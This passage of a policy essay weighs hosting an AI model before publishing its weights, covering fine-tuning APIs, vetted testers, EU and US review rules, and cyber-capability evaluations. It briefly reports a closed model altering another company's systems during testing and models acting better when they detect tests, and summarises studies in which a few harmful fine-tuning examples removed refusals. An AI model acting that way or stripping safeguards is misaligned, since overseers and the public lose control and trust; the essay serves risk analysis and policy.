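
Misuse of open weights is less worrying on another company's API than on a private machine, because the company could detect it and close the account. But the model's developer won't see that company's records unless the company shares them, and companies differ in how carefully they look for misuse. A misuser worried about bans can choose the least careful company, or one that serves a modified version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

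### What a developer can learn after release

After publishing the weights, a developer can look for misuse indirectly, for example by examining the derivatives that people post on sites like Hugging Face. These include thousands of text models tuned to disable safeguards. The developer can download and test these derivatives, which gives direct evidence of how people have changed the weights.

Derivatives are hard to count accurately because people don't have to say which model they started from. Casper and colleagues report that researchers can test whether two models are related using few resources, but that mapping the relationships among all the models on a site would take millions of comparisons, and people may upload thousands of new models every day. Existing methods also work less well on models merged from several others. A developer can hide an identifying mark, or watermark, in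 a model's weights, but common changes such as compression and fine-tuning can make it undetectable.

Even a complete list of what people have published would not show what they do with it. Download counts don't show this either. The three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b may include repeated downloads by the same automated systems, while a single download by a company can serve thousands of customers.

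Incident reports start from a harm and trace it back to a model. This works best when the output is evidence, as with abusive imagery made with open image models. It is often impossible to tell which model wrote a piece of text. OpenAI could judge that the posts attacking Takaichi probably hadn't come from its models, but it couldn't tell which model, if any, had produced them. Tse and colleagues add that a host can mark its outputs as AI-generated, while someone running a model locally can remove or avoid the mark. Investigators are therefore likely to undercount harm done with open models, because they will record some incidents without knowing that a model was involved.

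Tse and colleagues recommend studying abuse of comparable hosted systems, which is a sensible way to learn about *kinds* of misuse. A developer that reads about agents rewriting malware on Claude should look for the same behaviour among users of its open model and warn the companies that serve the model.

Using hosted-service records to estimate the *amount* of misuse of an open model brings back the selection problem, and the estimate can fall when misuse is rising. Suppose hosted services improve their safeguards and ban more accounts, and some of the banned users switch to an open model. Recorded misuse on the hosted services falls, while misuse of the open model rises. A developer relying on those records would wrongly conclude that misuse of its open model was falling too.

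## How a hosted period could be made to show more

Besides offering a standard service, a developer could use the hosted period to let customers train private copies, hand the weights to selected testers, or give people it trusts a version that doesn't refuse. This would reveal some of what a standard service can't show at all, such as how the model behaves after its refusals are removed.

### Fine-tuning without handing over the weights

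With a fine-tuning API, a customer uploads examples. The provider trains a private copy of the model on them, keeps the copy on its own servers, and lets the customer send it requests. Some services allow more control. On Thinking Machines' Tinker, users also write their own training loop and choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training.

Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, describe how risky such a service can be. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning API to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20. The resulting model answered a wide range of harmful requests, including some for malware, though they had never trained it on those tasks. They inferred that the training had removed refusals in general rather than teaching the model anything new. Ten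 examples were also enough for Llama-2-Chat, whose weights anyone could download, so the closed model's safeguards were no harder to get round than the open one's. Screening the uploads wouldn't have solved the problem, because 10 to 100 examples that moderation tools didn't flag also worked.

That experiment is old, and providers may screen uploads better now. But in 2026, Casper and colleagues still listed detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem.

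These results are bad news for a company that wants to keep its model closed, but they give a developer that plans to publish the weights anyway a reason to offer fine-tuning first, because it can watch what happens when people train the model. The provider can also monitor the fine-tuned copies, put filters around them and close accounts. Thinking Machines therefore places the risk of a fine-tuning API below that of publishing the weights, though above that of an ordinary API.

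### Leaving the training data unrestricted

If a provider screens the training data that customers upload, malicious customers have a reason to disguise it, and the provider then has to detect the disguised data. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer preparing an open release can avoid this problem by leaving the data unrestricted, since it wants to see realistic misuse.

Casper and colleagues make this point in a footnote explaining why they leave the detection problem off their list, and they don't work out how anyone would run such a service. It would be useful because the developer would see which datasets people bring and could test the copies of the model trained on them. Each paying customer would, in effect, be making another attempt to find out what the weights can do.

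The first of three problems is that customers would still know the developer was watching, so the people with the most to lose would probably stay away.

A period without incidents on a fine-tuning API would also leave many modifications untested, because customers usually can't merge the model with another one, prune it (delete some of its parameters) or edit particular weights. Researchers have found that each of these changes can weaken a model's safety, and Casper and colleagues note that most work on tamper resistance has looked only at fine-tuning.

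The third problem is the hardest to design around. If a customer trains a copy to write ransomware, the developer can either run it and help make ransomware, or step in and no longer observe realistic misuse. It could compromise by accepting any training data but blocking the copy's dangerous answers. It would then learn what the data did to the model, the more valuable half of the evidence, while giving the customer little help. But misusers would presumably leave once they found their copies were useless, so the developer wouldn't learn how people use such a copy over several weeks.

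The invented example from earlier gives a rough idea of how much a fine-tuning API could add. In that example, half of the dangerous models could show their danger without modification, and a quiet period lowered the probability of danger from 10% to 8.6%. Suppose another 40% of the dangerous models would show their danger if a customer fine-tuned them for the purpose, and the developer, which can read the training data, would recognise 80% of these cases. If there is a 25% chance that anyone does this on a monitored service, hosting catches an extra 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 8% of dangerous models. With false alarms unchanged, a quiet period then lowers the probability of danger to 7.8%. If someone were certain to do it, a quiet period would lower the probability to 5.3%.

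So most of the possible gain depends on whether anyone tries, and a developer can make sure that someone does by hiring them.

### Testers who have no reason to hide

Vetted testers are people the developer has checked and invited to look for harmful uses. They don't fear a ban and want the developer to see what they find, so the selection problem mostly disappears. But they are imitating misusers, and may not think of what a real misuser would try.

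What testers can find depends on what the developer gives them:

| What the tester gets | What it can show | What it still can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary hosted model | Prompts that get past the safeguards | What the model can do when it never refuses |
| A hosted version with reduced refusals | Ability at dangerous tasks, without the refusals in the way | What further training would add |
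| A fine-tuning API with no limits on data | The effect of training on specialist or harmful data | Merging, pruning and direct editing |
| The weights themselves | Anything the tester has the skill, money and time to try | What a better-equipped attacker could do |

Developers already use the second arrangement with the US government. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has completed more than 40 model assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, and developers sometimes give it versions with weaker safeguards so it can look for national security risks.

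Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors the fullest access for an open-weight release. They argue that because attackers will be able to modify the model directly, auditors need the weights and the model's internal states, and developers should treat tests under harmful fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. Direct access can also lead to discoveries that nobody would make through an API. Thinking Machines gives the example of researchers who studied downloaded weights and found that a model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its internal activity and on the first few tokens of its answer.

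Outsiders who are given the weights might leak them, which would end the staged release early. A developer can reduce this risk by having auditors work on its own machines. Casper and colleagues also discuss technical ways of sharing part of a model. In a split deployment, some layers run on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server, so outsiders can't run the whole model themselves. But attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions, and the method is slow for language models because the device and server have to communicate for every token. Another idea is to release the model in encrypted form, but existing tools can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading open-weight models.

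Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to test Inkling, the open-weight model it released in July 2026. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at vulnerable users, FAR.AI at weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research at behaviours such as scheming and sabotage. None found a capability that would meaningfully raise the risk above what existing open-weight models pose. The company also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and these did no better on its tests of dangerous abilities than other open models.

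This is more than most developers report. But while Thinking Machines describes training the model to stop refusing, it doesn't mention training it to get better at the harmful tasks, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It also doesn't say whether the four organisations could modify the weights. Its results are therefore good evidence that Inkling is unremarkable without its refusals, but weaker evidence about what it could do after a skilled team modified it.

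### A new release mode calls for new tests

Tse and colleagues propose that developers re-test the affected parts of a model, rather than rely on earlier safety assessments, whenever its training data, post-training, architecture, tool use or release mode changes materially. Publishing a hosted model's weights changes its release mode even if the weights themselves stay the same.

The rule takes less work to follow than it sounds, because it covers only what the change affects. Once the weights are published, users can remove refusals and skip filters, and the developer's monitoring stops, so any conclusion that relied on one of these needs new evidence. The developer needn't repeat tests of how well the model summarises contracts, because publication doesn't change that ability.

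The same framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by risk. In the yellow zone, where a developer may release only with restrictions or in stages, one option is to host the model on an API while evaluating whether to release the weights. So Tse and colleagues treat hosting as something a developer can do during the evaluation, not as part of the evaluation.

OpenAI had taken a similar position in its March 2024 comment to NTIA. It wanted developers to test modified versions of open models, and it said it already did some of this testing, such as when it assessed GPT-4's usefulness for biological threats. OpenAI thought developers should assess catastrophic risk for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, since the assessment would cost a small fraction of that. It would not have asked the same for small training runs, where the risk was low and an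 assessment could take up much of the budget. Tse and colleagues likewise suggest lighter measures for models well below the frontier.

### What governments ask for

The European Union comes closest to requiring such tests. Its AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and developers can meet them by following a Code of Practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Code exempts free, open-source models from its documentation duties only if they pose no systemic risk. Tse and colleagues write that it requires evaluations, adversarial testing, reports of serious incidents and cybersecurity protections for openly licensed models that do pose such a risk.

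Signatories of the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) accept that they will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless less advanced ones can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Arguably, the state of the art for an open-weight model now includes attacking the weights. The chapter also requires independent outside evaluators, but exempts a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this judgement rests partly on comparable benchmark scores. Such scores would be a poor basis for judging open weights, since two models with the same scores can differ greatly after a few steps of training.

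The Code also comes close to advising developers to host first. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Code's examples of safety mitigations include phased access, which starts with an API for registered users and widens after successful monitoring. This is a sensible way to limit harm. The reasoning becomes doubtful only if a developer treats the monitoring as its main evidence about the risks of releasing the weights.

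Many developers of leading open models haven't signed. The European Commission lists Mistral AI, OpenAI and Google among the signatories, but not Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. Developers that haven't signed still have to comply with the Act itself if it applies to them.

In the United States, the most relevant technical guidance, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is still a draft, the second that the standards agency has put out for comment. Consultation closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no final version. According to a passage the Federation of American Scientists quoted from the guidance, offering fine-tuning through an API can significantly limit a developer's options for preventing jailbreaks, while sharing the weights can significantly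 limit its options for monitoring and responding to misuse.

The US government also runs a voluntary review of advanced models, under an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and it includes a statement that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework in September, so outsiders can't check the wording. Sources told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that the government could add open models later.

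This leaves a gap for models that are hosted first. The government could review such a model as a closed, hosted service while its weights are private, but nothing that Axios reports would bring it back for a second review when the developer decides to publish them. The American AI Security Act, a bill now in Congress, may have a similar gap. It would make reviews mandatory before a model's initial release and before deployment "following substantial modifications", according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A developer that publishes the same weights it has been hosting hasn't modified the model, so it might not need a second review.

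MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues against exempting open models. He considers whether to publish the weights a business decision that doesn't change the developer's duty to reduce foreseeable risks. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark model. During cybersecurity testing, version 1.1, which was closed, reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to let version 1.2 skip tests that version 1.1 would face.

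He considers the objection that a review would be pointless because bad actors will strip the safeguards out of whatever the government approves. He replies that people can also strip them out of closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave them out. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the government would still learn little about the copies bad actors use if it reviewed only the intact model. A stronger reply is that the government can review the model without its safeguards, as CAISI already does with some closed models. If safeguards are easy to remove, that is a reason to test the model this way rather than to skip the review.

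MacCarthy also thinks the government could enforce a ban on models that fail. Most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and US law can reach both. Foreign developers are a bigger obstacle for a voluntary scheme. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models like Kimi K3 or Qwen. MacCarthy proposes making compliance a condition of selling in the American market and seeking a narrow agreement with China.

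The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories some protection from antitrust law in return for publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model has passed independent risk evaluations. The stated condition for release does not include the model's record during hosted deployment.

### Do tests on the weights make hosting unnecessary?

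Tests on modified weights are more informative than a hosted period without incidents, and they can be run without customers, so a developer might reasonably skip the hosted period. Thinking Machines recommends offering a fine-tuning API as a stage before releasing weights. But it made Inkling's weights and hosted fine-tuning available at the same time, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported, and relied on its tests.

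The invented numbers support this argument. After the model passed the test, the probability of danger was 2.4%. If the developer then hosts the model for six quiet months, the probability falls only to 2.0%, a small reduction for such a long wait. This assumes the two kinds of evidence are independent.

The best reply is that a test covers only the risks somebody thought to test for. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 comment that it can learn only so much in a laboratory because it can't predict all the ways people will abuse its systems, and its experience with GPT-3 supports this. Its later test attack on gpt-oss covered biology and cybersecurity, so it couldn't measure the risk of fraud. A hosted period can show that fraud needs testing too, and the developer can then train a copy of the model to commit fraud and measure how good it gets.

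Real use has another advantage over testing, because a model is less likely to mistake millions of ordinary conversations for a test. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, so a model may behave better in the laboratory than elsewhere.

But the reply justifies less hosting than it might seem to, because a developer can often learn which harms to test for from its previous model or from the misuse reports that other companies publish. It needs to host the new model only to learn about new uses, which are most likely when the model can do something its predecessors couldn't, such as work unattended for days. Good tests and other people's records may be enough for a model that resembles several already available. Hosting is worth the time when a model is new in some important way, provided the developer turns what it sees into tests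 and runs them before it releases the weights.

### A release in six steps

Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should pause the process. The sequence below is one way to answer both questions for a model near the frontier. It assumes that the developer writes down its limits before starting, when it is less tempted to adjust them.

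| Step | What it can establish | What would stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer removes the refusals and trains the model towards serious harms | Roughly what an attacker with a stated budget could get from the weights | The modified model exceeds the limit for any harm |
| 2. Outside testers attack the full weights | Whether the developer's own attack was good enough | The testers exceed the limit, or do so much better that the developer no longer trusts its estimate |
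| 3. The public uses a standard hosted service | Everyday faults, unexpected uses, and kinds of misuse to add to the tests | A serious fault that the developer can't correct |
| 4. Vetted customers fine-tune private copies | What honest adaptation does to refusals and abilities | Ordinary training produces a dangerous ability |
| 5. The developer freezes the weights and repeats the attacks, adding the harms it learned about from customers | Whether the earlier results hold for the exact weights it will publish | Any result above the limit |
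| 6. A group that didn't build the model reviews the evidence | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given what people can already download | A gap in the evidence that matters to the decision |

If one of the early attacks on a model succeeds, the developer can still offer the model as a hosted service, as long as its safeguards are good enough. But the developer shouldn't plan to publish those weights.

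Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer measures how much a model helps with cyberattacks on a scale from 0 to 100, and decides in advance not to publish any model that scores above 50 after modification. The model scores 12 in the form customers would use. The developer's own attack raises this to 41, and an outside team with better training data reaches 46. Both scores are under the limit, so the developer goes ahead with hosting. It has also learned that its own attack probably scores about five points lower than a good attacker's would.

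The next three months are quiet. The monitors catch some customers using the model to run fake investment chats, which nobody had thought to test, so the developer adds fraud to its list of things to test. Honest customers complain that the model gives up halfway through long programming jobs. The developer fixes this with more post-training, and everyone is happier with the result.

The developer then freezes the weights and repeats the attacks. On fraud, the modified model does no better than models that anyone can already download. On cyberattacks, the developer's attack now reaches 48 and the outside team's reaches 53, because the ability to finish long programming jobs also helps the model finish long intrusions. The result is over the limit, so the developer does not release the new weights. It can keep hosting the new version behind its safeguards. It could also still publish the older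 weights, which stayed under the limit but stop work too early, once it has tested them for fraud as well.

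## What waiting changes even if hosting reveals nothing

A developer can have good reasons to delay releasing a model's weights even if it learns nothing from hosting the model. Other developers may publish comparable weights first, so that its own release adds less to what misusers can already get. People who defend computer networks or screen DNA orders also gain time to prepare. Neither benefit is evidence about the model, and a developer could get both without hosting it, provided it warned the defenders.

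A quiet hosted period can easily get credit for reassurance that comes from other events. For example, a developer may feel safer publishing in December than in June because three rivals published similar weights in the autumn, not because its own customers behaved well.

### What a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) for judging open models by their marginal risk. Tse and colleagues draw on this work and write that an open model adds very little risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. They also complain that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

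NTIA applied the same idea in its July 2024 report. Its *Recommendations* concluded that there wasn't enough evidence about marginal risks either to justify restricting model weights or to rule out future restrictions. NTIA wanted the government to be able to intervene if marginal risks came to substantially outweigh marginal benefits.

Waiting shrinks the benefits of release as well as the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model would cause $10 million of damage and bring $6 million of benefits each month. In five months, someone else will publish an equally good open model, and from then on this release will make no difference to either figure.

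| When the developer publishes | Added damage | Added benefit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $50 million | $30 million | −$20 million |
| In three months, if nothing else changes | $20 million | $12 million | −$8 million |
| In three months, if defenders have cut the damage to $4 million a month | $8 million | $12 million | +$4 million |
| In five months | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Waiting for substitutes reduces the harm and the benefit of a release by the same proportion, so it can't turn a harmful release into a beneficial one. If the benefits had been $12 million a month, waiting three months would have cut the net gain from $10 million to $4 million. Expecting substitutes is therefore a reason to wait only if the developer thinks that releasing before they arrive would do more harm than good, or isn't sure. An unsure developer has less to lose from a wrong decision when substitutes are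 two months away than when they are five months away.

Preparation by defenders is a better reason to wait, because it reduces the damage and leaves the benefits alone.

The example also assumes that somebody else publishes. If every developer waited for a rival to go first, nobody's marginal risk would fall.

### Which models count as substitutes

A hosted model is harder to misuse than a downloadable one with the same test scores, because it comes with filters, logs and the threat of a ban. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but their result probably understates the difference, because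 anyone who has GLM-5.3's weights can remove its refusals altogether.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe goes further and treats a privately run open model as a bigger problem than a stronger hosted one. He argues that no single task is the bottleneck for most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks. This is a forecast, and many criminals still use monitored services. A hosted model may be a good enough substitute for a private one when a misuser's requests look ordinary, but it isn't when the misuser needs secrecy or a modified model.

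CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview, all closed models. CAISI tested those three with their system-level safeguards switched off, and the public can't get them in that form, so their higher scores don't show that publishing GLM-5.2 added nothing. In a separate check on ten of the tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused.

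A fairer comparison is with the open models that people could already download when Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro was among the strongest of these. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of CAISI's set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and CAISI estimated from a sample that DeepSeek V4 Pro's score was about 32%. By this measure, GLM-5.2 added modestly to what open models could already do.

A few weeks later, the comparison had changed again. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 at 24%. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Moonshot AI, K3's developer, planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. Once those weights were public, a developer that had withheld a model just like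 GLM-5.2 since June could have published it and added little to the hacking ability available to anyone able to run K3.

The last condition matters because a model that needs a rack of data-centre chips is no substitute for one that runs on a laptop if the misuser has only a laptop. The two models must also be equally open to modification, since models with equal scores can still differ greatly, as the experiments on suppressed knowledge showed. So the developer should compare modified versions of both models, separately for each kind of misuser it worries about.

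### How far behind open models are

Open models have tended to match the hacking ability of closed ones after some months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

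The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. On long simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it is bad at hacking or bad at following a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

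Other estimates are close. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months from the research firm Lyptus. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, using an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. These estimates come from different tests of different models, so they don't show whether the gap has widened or narrowed since July.

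AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. In 2024, NTIA called a similar idea the "policymaking runway". It pointed out that restrictions on weights work best before any open model has a given ability.

The gap doesn't measure how much time one developer's delay gives defenders, because that also depends on when rivals publish. If a developer waits three months and a rival publishes equally capable weights after one, defenders get one month. The gap is also an average of past experience, and AISI warned that it doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

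### Secrecy while defenders make repairs

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser usually tells the browser's maker privately and keeps quiet until there is a fix, a practice called responsible disclosure. In its 2024 comment to NTIA, OpenAI suggested treating a dangerous model similarly. If rigorous tests show that a model poses severe risks to the public, its developer could notify the companies that run essential infrastructure, or limit access through an API, before any wide release. This would give defenders time and motivation to prepare.

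Tse and colleagues compare the risk a model creates with society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm. If that capacity grows, a model that was too dangerous to publish one year can be acceptable to release later, even though its weights haven't changed.

There is some evidence that a head start helps. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to similar models. This is Anthropic's own account, and the vulnerabilities still have to be fixed once found. The defenders found them because they had the model and were looking for flaws, so a developer that hosts its model for six months without warning anyone shouldn't expect the same result.

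OpenAI's analogy has limits, though. A single flaw no longer needs to be kept secret once most users have installed the fix. But a model that can find flaws can keep finding them in any software, including software that nobody has written yet, so defenders will still have work to do after they repair what it finds today.

Repairs can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. With about $1,000 of computing, it could produce an attack that reads a victim's files when the victim loads a web page. A burst of repairs before a model's release is therefore most useful if users receive the updates before attackers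 can obtain the weights.

Restricted access leaves out some of the people who need to prepare. Baptista and Chen, reporting on the launch of GLM-5.3, describe Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai was promoting its own product, but its objection to restricted access is fair. Volunteers who maintain a widely used program may not qualify as trusted partners, and they can't fix flaws they don't know about.

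### Dangers that a few months can reduce

How much preparation is possible depends on the danger. Some of the entries below are judgements about what seems feasible, since nobody has measured most of this.

| Danger | What defenders could do in a few months | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software that someone maintains | Find and fix many flaws, and deliver the updates | Flaws nobody found, and users who update late |
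| Attacks on old systems that can't be updated | Disconnect some of them from the internet | Systems that are too important to disconnect and too expensive to replace quickly |
| Biological weapons | Improve the checks that some DNA suppliers make on orders | Suppliers that don't check, and slow detection of outbreaks |
| Fraud and manipulation | Warn the public about particular tricks | People who never hear the warning, and new tricks |
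| Sexual images of real people or children | Very little | Small open models that already make such images |

Preparation works best when a known group of people can make a known fix and distribute it quickly, as with maintained software. Screening DNA orders is harder because a misuser needs to find only one careless supplier, and better public health monitoring takes money and staff that governments rarely find in a few months. For abusive images, the delay comes too late. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* noted in 2024 that people were making them with open models of under 10 billion parameters, so withholding a large new model would do nothing about images made with these smaller ones.

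Even with computer security, defenders may not use the time. In December 2026, after new tests by AISI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old system they can't update or monitor. The centre's Peter Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Organisations that have ignored it for years may well not act on it if given another three months.

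The tests behind that warning also show how quickly the threat can change. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than the earlier one and no planted way in. Both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Haigh cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Still, defenders who spent the summer preparing for attackers with a model like Mythos Preview may eventually face open models that are considerably better.

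### Test results that go out of date

While the developer waits, other people get better at modifying models, and computing gets cheaper. Tests run at the start of the wait may therefore underestimate what attackers could do by the end.

A larger token budget alone can make a model much more capable. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex two million tokens per task, it succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. With the same weights and ten million tokens, it succeeded half the time on tasks that take them 10.5 hours. If a developer tests with the smaller budget because that is what a typical attacker can afford this year, the results will understate what attackers can do once they can afford the larger one.

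The cost of a given level of ability can fall quickly. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. Better training methods can also raise ability. *GLM-5.3* more than doubled its predecessor's scores on exploitation benchmarks with the same base model.

Limits based on a model's size become outdated in the same way. NTIA observed that Llama 3 8B beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, even though Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the government's definition of a potentially dangerous model and Llama 2 70B met it.

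Publishing quickly, while the test results are fresh, doesn't stop attackers' methods from improving afterward. In the earlier example, the developer won't publish a model that scores above 50 after modification, and the outside team reached 46. If better methods add one point a month, the model will pass the limit in the fifth month whether or not its weights are public by then. A developer that has waited can repeat the test and decide not to publish, which is no longer possible if it published in the first month.

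Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported a two-week wait for GLM-5.3, and little may change in so short a time. However long the wait, published weights stay in circulation for years, so a developer needs a margin for improvements made after release.

### Small steps that add up

If each release is compared with the latest open models, new releases appear to add less risk as those models become more capable, even if the total risk is rising fast. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound, and Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about gpt-oss.

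The summer of 2026 gives a rough illustration. Open models' scores on ExploitBench rose from 24% in June (GLM-5.2) to 32% in July (Kimi K3) and 54% in August (GLM-5.3), though the last figure is Z.ai's own, so the comparison is inexact. K3's gain of 8 points over the previous best open model looked modest, but the rise from June to August was 30 points.

Waiting can hide this accumulation from the developer. A developer that holds its model back until rivals have caught up can truthfully report that its release adds almost nothing. But the rivals may have justified their own releases by the same comparison with earlier models. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed what they should be willing to release. Developers could start by reporting how each release compares with the models available that day and with those available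 on a fixed earlier date.

A developer can't use the second comparison to decide whether to release a model. Withholding it because of the risks that other companies' releases have created may achieve nothing, since misusers can download those models instead. The comparison is more useful to governments and defenders, who have to deal with the total risk from all releases.

### Evidence that waiting delays

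NTIA opposed restrictions on releasing model weights in 2024, partly because they would make it harder to learn whether restrictions were needed. It thought prohibiting release would limit "crucial evidence-gathering", and researchers, regulators and companies would learn less about the technology. When people can download a model, thousands of them study it, adapt it and report what goes wrong, and a developer can't reproduce all of that itself.

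NTIA considered requiring staged release, in which access widens as the developer evaluates the risks, and cited Barrett's advice to host a model before releasing its weights. It preferred to have the government monitor open models and keep the option of restricting them later. It also pointed out that if other countries kept publishing weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did.

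This argument is stronger against a ban than against a delay, because a delay only postpones the evidence. NTIA's judgement that the evidence was insufficient also predates open models that can build working attacks on a browser. AISI wrote in 2026 that publishing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. Releasing such a model to learn what people do with its weights would mean accepting that risk.

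Weaker open models can supply some of the same evidence at much less risk. Researchers can use them to study how people strip out refusals, which modified copies spread, and how long hosting sites take to remove the worst ones. Extending a delay to models well below the frontier would lose this evidence and prevent little harm. Delaying only the most capable models would preserve most of it, though nobody would yet know from open use what those models' new abilities make possible.

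## What models hosted first and opened later have shown

A few developers have withheld a model's weights for days, months or a year before publishing them. The earliest well-known example involved no hosting, but it is one of the best documented.

### GPT-2 and its smaller relatives

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It published versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Anyone could download and modify each smaller version while OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the next.

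Early access to GPT-2's weights let outsiders run experiments that a standard hosted service would not have allowed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model on material from four extremist ideologies and found that the resulting models could write propaganda for them. OpenAI therefore knew before the final release that extremists could use modified copies.

OpenAI also had some idea of how much more dangerous the full model would be. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the model's size, but the second added less than a third as much credibility as the first. For the risk of credible machine-written text, at least, the 774-million version released in August was a good guide to the full model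 released in November.

Smaller models won't always be such good guides to larger ones. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2. It could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt, which GPT-2 did poorly. Someone who had spent a year studying modified copies of GPT-2 would have learned little about this ability.

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. About a week earlier, a Harvard student named Max Weiss had used a fine-tuned GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. The website accepted them, and they made up more than half of all the comments on the proposal. Weiss did this to demonstrate a weakness, and he later withdrew the comments and published what he had done. Someone with worse motives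 could have done the same without disclosing it.

The staged release also gave OpenAI less time than it had planned. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they had trained from scratch, so OpenAI's decision in November about releasing its own mattered less than it would have in February.

### Stable Diffusion and the images that came later

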